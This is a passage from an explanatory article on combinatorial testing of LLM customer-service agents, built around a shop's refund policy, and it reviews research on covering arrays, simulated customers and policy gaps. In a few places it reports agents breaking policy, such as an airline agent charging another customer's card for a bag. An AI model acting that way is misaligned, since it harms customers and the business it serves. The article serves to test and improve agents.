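modulo 3. The first four columns are the 27-row array from earlier. The whole table includes every pair of the ten factors three times, by a standard construction that Grömping describes for up to 13 three-valued columns. It also includes 2,844 of the 3,240 triples, or 88%. For about twice the price of pairwise testing, the shop gets all the triples it asked for and most of the others.

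However, the formula can produce rows that violate constraints. Three of its rows have a partly delivered order that is past its return window, which cannot happen in a shop that follows the EU rule. The tester can change the return window in those rows to "last day". But they were the only rows that paired an expired window with no promotion or with a request for store credit, so the array needs a 28th row to cover those two pairs.

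The tester tells a tool such as ACTS which groups of factors need a higher strength. The tool then finds rows that satisfy all the strengths and constraints, though not always in the smallest possible number.

### Requests that must be in the set

Testers often want to include particular requests, such as one that went wrong last month. They can give these to the generator as required rows, and it adds only the rows needed to complete the array. *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* describes an early tool, PairTest, that could extend an existing set of tests in this way and revise it when the factors or constraints changed. A team with 50 hand-written tests can therefore keep them and generate the missing rows.

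A required row may not add any tests. If the shop wants to test a split shipment in a foreign currency with an expired promotion and payment by card, the relabelled nine-row array already contains that request. If it also wants the same request with an active promotion, it needs more than nine rows, because the two requests share several pairs and nine rows can cover every pair only if none repeats. Required rows are also the simplest way to include a known combination of five or six values without raising the strength of the whole array.

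### The order of events

Every array so far describes a request as a set of conditions that hold at the same time. The order of events can also matter, for example when the agent has to exchange the coat before it opens the return for the boots.

A sequence covering array deals with this. Each row lists the same events in some order, and every possible order of any t events appears in at least one row, possibly with other events in between. For t = 2, two rows are always enough, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed, however many events there are. Those two tests would expose the problem with the exchange.

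For t = 3, at least six rows are necessary, because three events have six possible orders. Suppose a customer has the coat and the boots but is still waiting for a scarf from the same purchase. Four events may happen: the scarf arrives, the customer exchanges the coat, the customer returns the boots, and the shop gives a goodwill credit. They can happen in 24 orders, but the six below contain every order of every three events, each exactly once.

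| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scarf arrives | exchange | return | credit |
| 2 | scarf arrives | credit | return | exchange |
| 3 | return | exchange | scarf arrives | credit |
| 4 | return | credit | scarf arrives | exchange |
| 5 | exchange | credit | scarf arrives | return |
| 6 | credit | exchange | return | scarf arrives |

If the agent fails only when a credit comes before an exchange and the exchange before a return, test 6 will trigger the failure. Constraints apply here too. If the shop gives a credit only after the last parcel has arrived, tests 4, 5 and 6 are impossible, but deleting them would also remove sequences that can happen, such as an exchange followed by a credit and then a return.

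NIST's failure counts left out software of this kind, so they are little help in choosing t for events. A team can still combine the two methods with little extra work by treating the order as an eleventh factor with six values. A pairwise array then needs at least 18 rows, because each of the six orders must appear with all three values of every other factor.

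## Turning a row of conditions into a test with a right answer

A row of a covering array is a list of codes. To run it, a tester needs an order that fits the codes, a customer request, and a decision about what the agent should do. Row 1 2 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0, for example, is the coat and boots request, from a member who has changed their mind and wants a refund within the return window.

### From ten digits to a conversation

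Eight of the ten conditions go into the shop's records. The tester creates a member's account and an order dated 1 March for a coat at €200 and boots at €60, both with 10% off. (The coat cost €90 in the original example, but at €200 the policy gives a clear answer.) The shop charges €180 on 2 March, when the coat ships and the euro is worth $1.15, and €54 on 16 March, when the boots ship and the euro is worth $1.08. The promotion ends on 10 March, and the second parcel arrives on 19 March.

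The tester also sets the test's date to 24 March. If the agent saw the real date, the return window would soon close and the test would cover a different row.

The customer states the other two conditions, which are the reason and the remedy. A language model usually plays the customer. Its instructions might be to say that it has changed its mind about the boots and wants its money back, to give the order number when asked, and to agree when the agent describes the refund. The instructions leave out the promotion and the exchange rate because the agent has to find those itself, so the simulated customer can get only two of the ten conditions wrong.

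If all goes well, the agent looks up the order, offers to refund €54 to the card, gets approval and issues the refund. The final check is for one return and one refund of €54 against the second charge, with no other changes. It should also confirm that the agent asked before refunding, which the shop's records may not show.

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates most of these steps. It turns each condition on the records into a table, a field and a required value, and checks that the database has them. It then looks for a matching record and, if there is none, alters one to match. Before the test, it replays the tool calls a correct agent would make, to confirm that an agent can pass. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) similarly checks that when the agent should refuse a request, the records contain the reason for refusing.

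For the final check, Quan and colleagues use ordinary code to examine tool calls and records, and a language model to examine what the agent said. The model has to quote the conversation, and code verifies the quotations. When they tested the three *τ²-Bench* agents, the final records did not show the violation in about 60% of the runs in which an agent broke a rule.

### Where factors come from

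The policy is the obvious source of factors, since most of its conditions could be one. Others can come from the agent's tools and the fields in the order records. If the refund tool takes a payment method as input, for example, the payment method is probably a factor. Complaints and reversed refunds can reveal conditions that nobody thought to write down.

Quan and colleagues had a language model collect rules from each agent's instructions, its tools and general knowledge of the business. Of the 369 rules left after filtering, 137 came from general knowledge alone. One such rule is that only a reservation's owner can change it. An airline agent broke this rule by adding a bag to another customer's booking and charging that customer's card, although nothing in its instructions or tools explicitly forbade this. But the general-knowledge rules were the least reliable. After the program had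 split the rules into separate scenarios, reviewers judged 80.6% of those from general knowledge correct, compared with 91.2% of those from the instructions. A person should therefore check such rules before building tests from them.

The return table has the same gap. None of its ten factors records whether the person asking is the buyer, so even the full set of 59,049 requests would not include one from a husband who wants a refund for his wife's boots. Raising the strength of an array can't help, because an array only combines the values already in the table.

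EDGEGEN uses policy rules as factors and builds requests that would break one or more of them. Because it tries every subset of the rules, Abichandani and colleagues limit it to the five most important, which gives 32 subsets. A pairwise array could cover every pair of ten rules in six tests.

### Grouping values into classes

The classification tree method, which Matthias Grochtmann and Klaus Grimm developed in 1993, gives testers a way to organise factors and values. The tester lists the aspects of a request that matter, divides each into classes that don't overlap, and divides a class further where the differences matter. Two branches of the tree for returns look like this:

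```
return request
├── currency
│   ├── home
│   └── foreign
│       ├── same rate for every charge
│       └── rate changed between charges
└── promotion
    ├── none
    └── used
        ├── still active
        └── expired
```

The ends of the branches are the values in the return table. Drawing them as a tree shows that a changed rate can occur only with a foreign currency. The method has no rule for deciding which aspects matter, and beginners tend to include too many.

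An unnecessary class adds a few tests, but merging two classes that the agent should treat differently can hide a failure completely. For example, the choice of exchange rate matters only when the coat's price is in a narrow band around €90. A tester who picked prices at random between €50 and €250 would hit that band about once in 36 tries.

A tester can check a class by working out the right answer for several concrete cases from it. If different rules decide those cases, the class needs splitting. It also helps to use a new concrete value each time the row runs and to test just above and just below every threshold in the policy.

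Orders also contain lists of parcels, items and charges, which complicates testing. *BOSQTGEN* (Asif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) breaks such inputs down into simple fields. A language model suggests values for each field, and the program combines them. It limits lists to three entries, on the assumption that small examples can trigger most faults. It also adds constraints so that a test can't give a value to the second entry of a list that has only one.

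The suggested values depend heavily on what information the model is given about a field. In a weather forecast example from Asif and colleagues, the model suggested −1, 0 and 5 for the low temperature when given only that the field was a whole number. When it was also given the field's name and the unit, Fahrenheit, its suggestions included 32, the freezing point. Without that value, the tests could easily miss a change in behaviour at freezing, however thoroughly they combined the others. Similarly, a model given a field called "amount" will probably not suggest a $100 promotion threshold unless it is also given the promotion's terms.

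BosqTGen's tests executed an average of 82% of the code in five web services, close to what hand-written tests achieved. That figure doesn't measure whether the results were right. The published algorithm also writes a separate test for each combination of values and fills the other fields at random. For the return table, it would write 405 tests to cover every pair of values, when 14 are enough. A shop would do better to take the fields and values from BosqTGen and give them to a covering-array generator.

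### When a language model plays the customer

Suppose one condition in the row is that the boots are defective. The simulated customer may leave this out, or say the boots are "not quite what I'd hoped", which sounds like a change of mind. It may also recite its instructions in a way no real customer would. In each case the agent faces a different request from the one in the row, and the test may count the simulated customer's mistake as the agent's failure.

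Simulated users often forget to mention conditions. In *From Conversation to Query Execution*, Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025) tested agents that answer questions about hospital records, and reran conversations in which the simulated user had made a mistake. Omitted conditions accounted for 41.8% of these mistakes, and ending the conversation too early for another 19.5%. By contrast, a manual review in *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found only 4 wrong responses out of 312 from simulated users. These users answered an agent's requests for help, which probably gave them less to keep track of.

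The agent's style can also affect the simulated customer. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, had the model Qwen3 235B play a customer making a series of bookings, with fallback options to try in a set order. The customer followed its own instructions completely in 62.8% of conversations when the agent said only which task had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the agent repeated the details of each attempt. A shop comparing two agents could therefore prefer the wordier one only because it helps the simulated customer remember.

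Those bookings took 11 to 38 steps, so a simple return should cause fewer problems. For long tasks, Teja and colleagues had the customer keep a written record of what it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. This raised the share of faithful conversations from 81.0% to 93.6% for medium-sized models, but lowered it from 25.2% to 16.8% for the smallest model.

Several checks can catch these mistakes:

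- **Missing conditions.** A program can write the customer's instructions from the row using a fixed template, and tell the customer to state the reason and remedy in its first message. Lee and colleagues check each message before the agent sees it, and the whole conversation afterwards. They rerun invalid conversations whether or not the agent succeeded. Rerunning only the failures would make the agent look better than it is.
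- **Softened conditions.** A second model can read the conversation without seeing the row and code the reason and remedy itself. If its codes differ from the row's, the test is invalid. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the same idea to check translated policy rules: a model describes each formal rule without seeing the original, and the program compares the two.
- **Implausible requests.** *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) requires the customer to stay plausible, consistent and focused on the goal, without being obstructive or too repetitive. People should also read a sample. In a pilot of a testing tool by Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, users found that an even split between typical and edge cases produced too many questions unlike those they expected. A shop should reword an implausible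 request but keep its conditions, because unusual combinations are the purpose of the test.

Tests can also miss failures when the customer is too helpful. With agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Quan and colleagues found violations of 6 rules when the customer just stated the request. They found violations of 89 rules when the customer varied how and when it gave information, for example by agreeing to a change before the agent had listed the details. A shop could add how the customer gives information to the table as another factor.

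### Deciding what the agent should have done

Working out the expected outcome is usually the part of a test that takes the most work. When working through the rows by hand, it helps to note which clause decided each answer, so that the shop knows which tests to revise when the policy changes. COPAL's record of what each reply must include and avoid serves a similar purpose. If two people decide some of the rows independently, their disagreements will often reveal unclear rules.

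A program that applies the policy can decide any number of rows. For the boots, it might contain these lines:

```
value_kept = price_of_goods_kept * exchange_rate
if value_kept >= 100:
    refund = amount_paid_for_returned_item
else:
    refund = total_paid - full_price_of_goods_kept
```

With the €200 coat, the value kept is above $100 at either exchange rate, so the refund is €54. With an €80 coat, the value kept is below $100 at either rate. The customer paid €126 for that order and keeps a coat whose full price is €80, so the refund is the €46 difference.

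The programmer can't complete the first line without choosing an exchange rate, so writing the program exposes the gap in the policy. But if the programmer picks a rate without asking anyone, the expected outcome of every test will rest on a guess. Language models can help write such programs. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model drafts formal rules from an agent's instructions and policy documents, and automatic critics send them back for revision. *Formal Policy Enforcement* requires a rule for every requirement in the policy and allows no others. Both systems decide whether an agent may take an action, so a shop would still need its own code to calculate refund amounts. If that code proves reliable, the agent should probably call it instead of calculating refunds itself.

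Comparing the final records with the expected ones makes checking automatic and accepts any order of steps that gives the right result. However, a person or a program still has to decide what the expected records should be, and the comparison misses mistakes that appear only in the conversation.

Testers can sometimes compare the results of two tests instead of deciding the right answer to each. This is called metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example that a number and its negative must have the same square, whatever that square is. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies the idea to agents by requiring two descriptions of the same task to lead to the same final state. In the return example, the refund shouldn't change if the customer gives the reason before the order number or mentions the weather.

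A relation can be used in thousands of tests, but it can't catch an agent that is consistently wrong. An agent that always refunds €60 for the boots would pass both of these comparisons. A plausible relation can also be false, such as the rule that a more expensive coat never reduces the refund for the boots. The refund is €46 with an €80 coat but €45.50 with an €85 coat, because the shop has a larger discount to take back. Since an agent's answers vary, a difference between two single runs may also be chance. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, recommend judging several runs together for this reason.

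A sensible approach to the return table would use a program to calculate the amounts, a person to check a sample of the program's answers and decide the awkward rows, and relations to test variations in wording.

### Combinations the policy does not settle

Neither a person nor a program can work out the right refund for the €90 coat from the policy. If the tester decides on €45 and the agent refunds €54, the test records a gap in the policy as an agent failure.

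In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found 17 such gaps in the airline and retail policies of *τ²-Bench*, 15 of them in the airline policy. They affected seven of the 50 airline tasks. Three models succeeded in 37% of their runs on those seven tasks and 51% on the others.

One gap in the policy is whether a customer who complains about a delayed flight but keeps the booking can have a certificate as compensation. The policy says the agent can offer one to a customer who complains and wants to change or cancel, "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". In Task 27, the benchmark expected a $150 certificate and no change to the flights. In one run, GPT-5 concluded that it had to change the flights before issuing the certificate, and did both. It had taken both of the expected actions, but it scored zero because the flights no longer matched the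 expected records.

None of the 12 runs on this task succeeded, but three of them ended after repeated tool errors rather than because of the unclear clause. The difference between 37% and 51% is also weaker evidence than it looks. Cao confirmed that a gap had affected a task only if at least one run on it failed, which lowers the 37% figure. GPT-5 accounts for most of the difference. It scored 32.1% on the seven tasks and 64.5% on the rest, while the other two models' scores differed by only about five points between the two sets.

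The two gaps in the retail policy affected no tasks, because the tools rejected the doubtful actions. A shop can therefore add a check to a tool to prevent harm from some gaps, even before it rewrites the policy.

In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the benchmark's expected answers show what the company really wants, and that the written policy is wrong where it disagrees. They wrote 30 new tasks around such disagreements. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on the new airline tasks 1% of the time, compared with 66% on the original airline tasks. The figure is low partly because they chose disagreements on which four leading models had consistently failed.

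PolicyBank gives the agent a memory of how to interpret each rule. A second model revises this memory after a tester explains what the agent should have done. This raised success on the new airline tasks to 74%, compared with 31% when the tester reported only whether the agent had passed or failed. Clarifications written by people raised success to 90%.

The memory can only be as good as the tester's interpretation of the policy. For the compensation clause, Choi and colleagues decided that a customer should get a certificate without changing the booking. The maintainers of *τ²-Bench* decided the opposite in a later version, *τ³-bench*, and removed the certificate from the expected answer to Task 27. An agent could therefore go from wrong to right on that task even though neither the agent nor the policy had changed.

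According to Cao, the maintainers revised all seven affected tasks but left the policy unchanged. Two of the tasks depend on whether a passenger with a basic economy ticket, which does not allow flight changes, can upgrade and then change flights. In the new version, one customer asks for this and the other refuses to upgrade, so the expected answers are opposite and the rule is still unclear. Cao recommends clarifying the policy instead, since one sentence would also settle the question for every future task.

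### Finding gaps with a decision table

A decision table can expose such gaps before any agent runs. It lists the possible combinations of conditions for one decision and gives the result for each. The table below covers the discount in the coat and boots order, where the customer keeps the coat. The third example swaps the two exchange rates.

| Coat at the rate of its own charge | Coat at the rate of the boots' charge | Discount | Example | Refund for the boots |
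|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | $100 or more | stays | €200 coat | €54 |
| $100 or more | under $100 | not settled | €90 coat | €54 or €45 |
| under $100 | $100 or more | not settled | €90 coat, rates swapped | €45 or €54 |
| under $100 | under $100 | lost | €80 coat | €46 |

Whoever fills in the third column will find that the policy doesn't settle two of the rows. For larger tables, *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) presents algorithms that find missing and overlapping rules. The algorithms treat each condition as a dimension of a space and each rule as a region within it. Any part of the space that no rule covers is a gap, and rules whose regions overlap may conflict. For example, "no refunds on final-sale items" and "refunds on defective items" conflict when a final-sale item is defective.

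A table for all ten factors would need 59,049 rows, so a shop should make a separate table for each decision and include only the conditions that affect it. The algorithms also can't find a condition that the author left out. For example, a table with a single column for the coat's value in dollars would look complete.

Cao reads the policy clause by clause, asking whether each clause covers the situation, handles boundary cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and depends on anything unstated. Cao found all 17 gaps this way before looking at any agent's runs.

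The shop could settle both rows by adding one sentence to its policy: "Convert the price of each item at the rate of the charge that paid for it." The refund would then be €54 for the €90 coat, and €45 with the rates swapped. Until the shop decides, the tester should accept either amount and report the result separately. Deleting the row would remove pairs of conditions that may appear in no other test. Using the €200 coat instead keeps those pairs and gives the test a right answer.

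## What combinatorial tests find in language models

A shop can run the tests once each row has a right answer, but a covering array is only one way to choose the rows. Few studies have compared covering arrays with other ways of choosing rows for tests of language models, and no one seems to have published results from running a covering array on an agent that changes records through tools. The closest published test is of a car's navigation assistant that looks up places online. The most detailed comparison involves models that answer questions about pictures.

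### Blurred pictures and misspelled questions

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) took 1,500 questions about pictures and altered the picture, the wording or both. They used five kinds of change to the picture, such as blur and heavy compression, and five to the wording, such as typos and letters misread by scanning software. Each kind had four strengths, so each question had 20 versions with only the picture changed, 20 with only the wording changed and 20 × 20 = 400 with both changed. None of the changes should affect the right answer. Wan and Wang tested four open models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters on every version, so they could work out afterwards what any smaller set of tests would have found.

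In one example, the model Qwen2.5-VL correctly answers "Black" when the picture is slightly blurred, and again when the question contains a few confused letters. With both changes, it answers "Brown".

To find such failures, Wan and Wang looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. Qwen2.5-VL passed 540 questions, but failed 155 of them (28.7%) under at least one joint change. For the newer Qwen3-VL, it was 170 out of 658 (25.8%). Across all the selected questions, the models failed only about 0.5% of the joint tests, because they typically failed an affected question on only about seven of its 400 joint changes. The average failure rate therefore doesn't show how many questions were affected.

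When Wan and Wang reran these failed tests, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable tests that had passed the first time failed when rerun. They also re-examined 71 cases in which a question had only one failure, and confirmed the failure in 57 of them.

### What 25 tests can find

Running 400 joint tests for every question takes a lot of compute, so Wan and Wang compared several methods of choosing 25 of them. The table shows the share of affected questions each method would have exposed.

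| How the tester chooses 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

The result of pairwise testing depends on which array is used. The best of the 64 arrays exposed 61% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 67% for Qwen3-VL, still slightly fewer than starting with the strongest changes exposed.

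The arrays did poorly because they split each joint change into four factors: the kind and strength of the picture change, and the kind and strength of the wording change. A set of 25 tests can include all 121 pairs of values for these factors, but it includes only 25 of the 400 four-way combinations, and the failures tended to occur at particular settings of all four factors.

Each array combines blur with letter confusions exactly once, at one of 16 possible combinations of strength. The "Black" question fails at four of those 16, so an arbitrary array has about a 25% chance of exposing the failure, compared with 23% for 25 random tests. If Wan and Wang had used only two factors, one with 20 picture changes and the other with 20 wording changes, pairwise testing would have required all 400 tests and found every failure.

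Starting with the strongest changes works better because severe damage causes more failures, and an array doesn't use this fact. But this approach would miss the "Black" question, which passes all 25 tests that have both changes at full strength. Of the questions that passed those 25 tests, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed at least one other test. This can happen because the program chooses which letters to alter separately at each strength, so a mild version can damage a word that the severe version leaves unchanged.

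The learned order ranks the 400 joint changes by how often they made the other three models fail on different pictures. Its advantage is largest when there is time for only a few tests. With ten tests, it exposed about 70% of the affected questions, compared with about 30% for strongest-first. Creating the order requires testing those three models thoroughly first, which took between 327,000 and 420,000 calls. Testing a new model on 300 questions then took only 10,000 to 13,000 calls, so the method makes sense mainly for a team that already has the earlier results.

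The return table has no natural equivalent of strongest-first, because its codes don't measure difficulty. Past failures look like a more useful guide. A shop that replaces its agent's model could begin with the requests that the old model got wrong. It is hard to know how well this would work, because the four models in the experiment are much smaller than those that companies usually use for agents. Blur and typing errors also don't change the right answer, whereas a split shipment or an expired promotion can.

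### A search that learns from failures

Another experiment comes closer to an agent's work. An in-car assistant has to find a place that fits a driver's request, such as "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4." *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes such requests with 13 factors. Some concern the place, such as its cuisine, rating and parking, and others how the driver speaks, including slang, missing words and fillers like "hm". The factors allow 11,664,000 combinations, and a language model turns each chosen combination into a sentence.

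Sorokin and colleagues tested two assistants. One searches a fixed collection of business listings. The other, BMW's system, uses tools to look up places through live online services and can also answer questions about the car. But each test sent it only a single message asking it to find a place.

STELLAR chooses its combinations by evolutionary search:

1. It starts with 20 random combinations and scores the assistant's answers.
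2. It favours the requests that produced the worst answers.
3. It makes new requests by swapping values between them and changing a few values at random. From an Italian restaurant rated 4 and a German bar rated 5, for example, it might make an Italian bar rated 5.
4. It scores the new answers and repeats the process for three hours.

The evolutionary search, random testing and four-way combinatorial testing each ran for three hours. The search found more failing requests than the other two methods with both assistants and every model, and its failure rate was on average 2.5 times as high. In a separate experiment, six models received requests for harmful content, described by eight factors. The search again found the most failures, while four-way and random tests did about equally well.

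These counts depend on scores from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed moderately with human ratings of the navigation answers, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.71. Its mistakes may favour the search, because the search produces more requests like those whose answers scored badly, including answers that were scored badly by mistake. Covering arrays and random tests don't react to the scores, so they don't concentrate on the judge's mistakes in this way.

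### Many failures or many kinds of failure

Many failing requests may come from a single weakness. Suppose the shop's refund function mishandles goodwill credits on foreign orders. Once an evolutionary search finds one request that fails for this reason, it can produce dozens more with different items, reasons and return windows, though one repair to the function would fix them all. STELLAR discards requests that are worded too similarly, but it would keep these because their wording differs.

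Sorokin and colleagues therefore also measured how varied the failures were. They pooled the failing requests from all the methods, used a program to group similar ones, and calculated the percentage of groups each method had reached.

| Experiment | Model | Evolutionary search | Four-way | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | DeepSeek-V2 16B | 79 | 89 | 89 |
| | Mistral 7B | 82 | 90 | 92 |
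| | DeepSeek-V3 | 79 | 88 | 89 |
| | Qwen | 86 | 91 | 91 |
| | GPT-4o | 93 | 91 | 93 |
| | GPT-5-Chat | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| Navigation, fixed listings | Mistral 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | GPT-5-Chat | 96 | 88 | 87 |
| Navigation, BMW's system | GPT-5-Chat | 99 | 95 | 96 |

On four of the six models that received harmful requests, four-way and random tests reached more groups than the search, though they found fewer failures. Sorokin and colleagues say this happened mainly on weaker models, where failures are easy to trigger. That explanation fits the three small models but is less convincing for DeepSeek-V3, one of the largest in the experiment. In the navigation tests, the search always did at least as well as the other methods.

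The groups are a rough measure of variety, because two very different requests can fail for the same reason. For BMW's system, Sorokin and colleagues also sorted the failures into nine types by the answers drivers would have received. The search found 91% of the cases in which a call to the system failed outright, but only 48% of those in which the assistant repeated the request without searching. An experienced tester had never seen two of the types. In one, a distorted word made the assistant misread what the driver wanted, as in "I could not find ae supermarket." In the other, the assistant told the driver to apply a technical filter. The search found 83% of the first type and 60% of the second, so the other methods also found failures that years of ordinary testing had missed.

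### The order of answer options

*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied sequence covering arrays to multiple-choice questions. A model should choose the same answer regardless of the order of the options. Six of the 24 possible orders of four options are enough to include every order of any three, as with the four events in the return example.

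Researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model at the time, questions from eight subjects in the original order and in six others. The model changed its answer at least once on 678 of 1,465 questions, or 46%. The share ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra. Many of the algebra answers were probably guesses, since the model got only 21% of them right in the original order.

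For four subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried all 24 orders. The six chosen orders exposed between 78% and 100% of the questions on which the model changed its answer in any of the 24. In business ethics, for example, they exposed 63 of the 70 such questions.

These are good results for a quarter of the work, but six random orders might have done as well, and the experiment didn't test this. If the model changes its answer in six of the 23 other orders, a random six of the 23 will include at least one of those 88% of the time. If it changes its answer in only three, the chance is still 62%. The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order, so order did not cause every change.

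A shop could use the method to test its agent on tasks where it has to choose from a list. If a customer asks about "my last boots order" and the lookup tool returns four orders, the agent should pick the same one however the tool sorts them. Six conversations, each with the list sorted differently, would be enough to cover every sequence in which any three of the four orders can appear.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues knew of only two earlier uses of combinatorial testing on language models. One replaced the words of a sentence with synonyms chosen with a pairwise array, and the other varied the wording of medical prompts.

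### Predicting joint effects without testing them

A tester who only needs a model's average accuracy may be able to predict it for most combinations. Arif and colleagues predict accuracy under three or four changes from tests with one or two. They tried this on four models that classify images or find objects in them and one that decides whether two questions mean the same thing, but not on a large language model.

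Three kinds of change, each absent or at one of five strengths, give 216 settings. Arif and colleagues ran the 91 settings with at most two changes and predicted accuracy for the other 125, which saved 58% of the work. More than 90% of the estimates for all 216 settings were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. For the settings with all three changes at medium or high strength, the largest error in average accuracy was about 11 points.

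They also found that, for the same number of tests, running those with the fewest changes first gave better predictions than picking tests at random. Wan and Wang did better by starting with the strongest changes, but they were trying to find failures, not to estimate an average. Tests with few changes help show the overall effect of each change, even when almost all of them pass.

An accurate average can hide individual failures, such as those on the 155 questions in Wan and Wang's experiment. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method can go wrong when three changes together have an effect that no pair of them has, and suggest running a small number of three-way tests if a tester suspects this.

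### The older dispute about random tests

Software testers have long disagreed about whether combinatorial tests find more faults than the same number of random tests. A controlled study by Schroeder, Bolaki and Gopu (2004), *Comparing the fault detection effectiveness of n-way and random test suites*, found no significant difference. Several other studies from the same decade, including one by Bell and Vouk (2005) on network software, found combinatorial tests more effective.

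Later work suggests that combinatorial tests have an advantage over random tests, but usually a small one. Ghandehari, Czerwonka and colleagues (2014) compared the two methods on the Siemens suite, a set of programs with several faulty versions each. Combinatorial tests did at least as well in most cases, and random tests were occasionally very slightly better. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* reports a difference of only 10% to 30% in how often the methods include the combination that causes a failure, when the strength of the array matches the size of the combination.

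The return table shows why the difference is about this size. A random request has a 1 in 9 chance of containing any given pair of values, so 14 random requests will miss that pair with probability (8/9)^14, or 19%, while the 14-row array always includes it. The table below gives the results of the same calculation for the smallest known arrays of higher strength.

| Size of the combination | Tests | Chance that the array includes it | Chance that random tests include it |
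|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 100% | 81% |
| 3 | 45 | 100% | 82% |
| 4 | 159 | 100% | 86% |

These are the chances of finding one particular fault. If many different requests can trigger a fault, both methods will probably find it, which may be why some studies showed no difference. The gap also narrows when the array is larger than necessary, since random testing then gets more attempts.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei calculated in *Random vs. Combinatorial Methods for Discrete Event Simulation* that, for 20 factors with four values each, a random set of 1,126 tests would include 98.8% of the four-way combinations. Their four-way array of the same size includes all of them, a small enough difference that it is not surprising that four-way and random tests performed alike in the STELLAR experiments.

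Kuhn and colleagues also ran their own experiment on a computer network simulator with 14 settings. They looked for deadlocks, in which the simulated network gets stuck. A pairwise array of 28 tests found none, while random sets of 28 found between 0.25 and 0.75 on average, depending on the amount of traffic. A four-way array of 752 tests found 14, while random sets averaged between 10 and 13. They concluded that random tests were slightly better than pairwise tests but worse than four-way tests.

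Neither result is strong evidence. Kuhn and colleagues tried many random sets but only one array of each strength, which they ran at five traffic levels. About 1.6% of the random tests caused a deadlock, so a random set of 28 tests would find none about 64% of the time. It is therefore not unusual for a single array to find none, and finding 14 deadlocks when random sets average about 12 could also easily be luck.

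Their explanation for the pairwise result is still useful. They found that the random sets contained more four-way and five-way combinations than the pairwise array did. A generator that always fills an array's leftover blanks with the same value misses combinations that the same tests could have covered. Kuhn and colleagues suggest filling the blanks at random, which requires no extra tests.

A much larger study supports the idea that the combinations in a test set matter more than the method that produced it. Qin and colleagues examined 295,624 test sets for eight open-source projects and found that the share of possible combinations a set contained was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults. By that measure, a random set that contains most of the combinations should do nearly as well as an array that contains them all.

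### Choosing a method for the return table

To be sure it has tried every pair of conditions, the shop needs a covering array or another set of tests that it has checked for missing pairs. In *SeqTG* (2026), which tested two common generators on 100 random sets of factors, the last 10% of the pairs took about 40% of the tests. A team with a large system and slow tests might reasonably stop early. But the return table needs only 14 tests, so stopping early would save little, and the last pairs are no less likely than the others to cause a failure.

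With an array, the shop also knows all the requests in advance, so one person can decide the 14 right refunds in about an hour. An evolutionary search chooses its next requests based on the results of the last ones, so a person or program has to judge each answer while the search runs. STELLAR ran about 1,000 tests at a time. Deciding the right refunds for that many would take 83 hours at five minutes each. Sorokin and colleagues avoided this work because a program could compare the place the assistant found with the one the driver asked for, and a language model could judge the rest. To do the same, a shop would first need a reliable program for calculating refunds.

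With such a program, a search is the better way to find many failures quickly, for example before a first launch, when the shop expects plenty of them. COPAL's deliberate search for conflicting rules worked for a similar reason. But the shop should judge progress by how many separate causes it has found and repaired, since the search may keep finding failing requests that all come from a single fault.

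The evidence on variety favours arrays and random tests for some models and evolutionary search for others, so it makes sense to combine them. The shop could start the search from the 14 rows of the array instead of 20 random combinations, so that every pair is tested at least once before the search starts to concentrate on failures. None of these experiments tested this approach, but it would add almost nothing to the cost.

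## Repeating tests and finding the combination responsible

Ordinary software usually gives the same result every time, so one test of each combination is enough. But an agent may refund the right amount in one run and the wrong amount in the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another, while Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs. A tester who saw a single score of 0.10 could not have known whether the model usually did badly on the task or had an unlucky run.

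This variation persists over a large set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that, across 60,000 runs of coding agents, a benchmark score from one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible. In the 1,140 runs of *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to those tools. The differences had no significant effect on success in that study, but when an agent handles a return, these details include the refund amount.

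### Repeats or new rows

If a combination makes an agent fail with probability p on each run, n independent runs will all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 30%, the chance of missing the problem is 70% with one run, 17% with five and 4% with nine. At a failure rate of 10%, the chance is still 39% with nine runs, and it takes 29 runs to bring it below 5%.

Running the 14-row pairwise array nine times takes 126 runs and costs $76 at the $0.60 per run given earlier. Running the 45-row array for triples nine times takes 405 runs and costs $243. A tester can also retest a pair in a new row where the other conditions are different.

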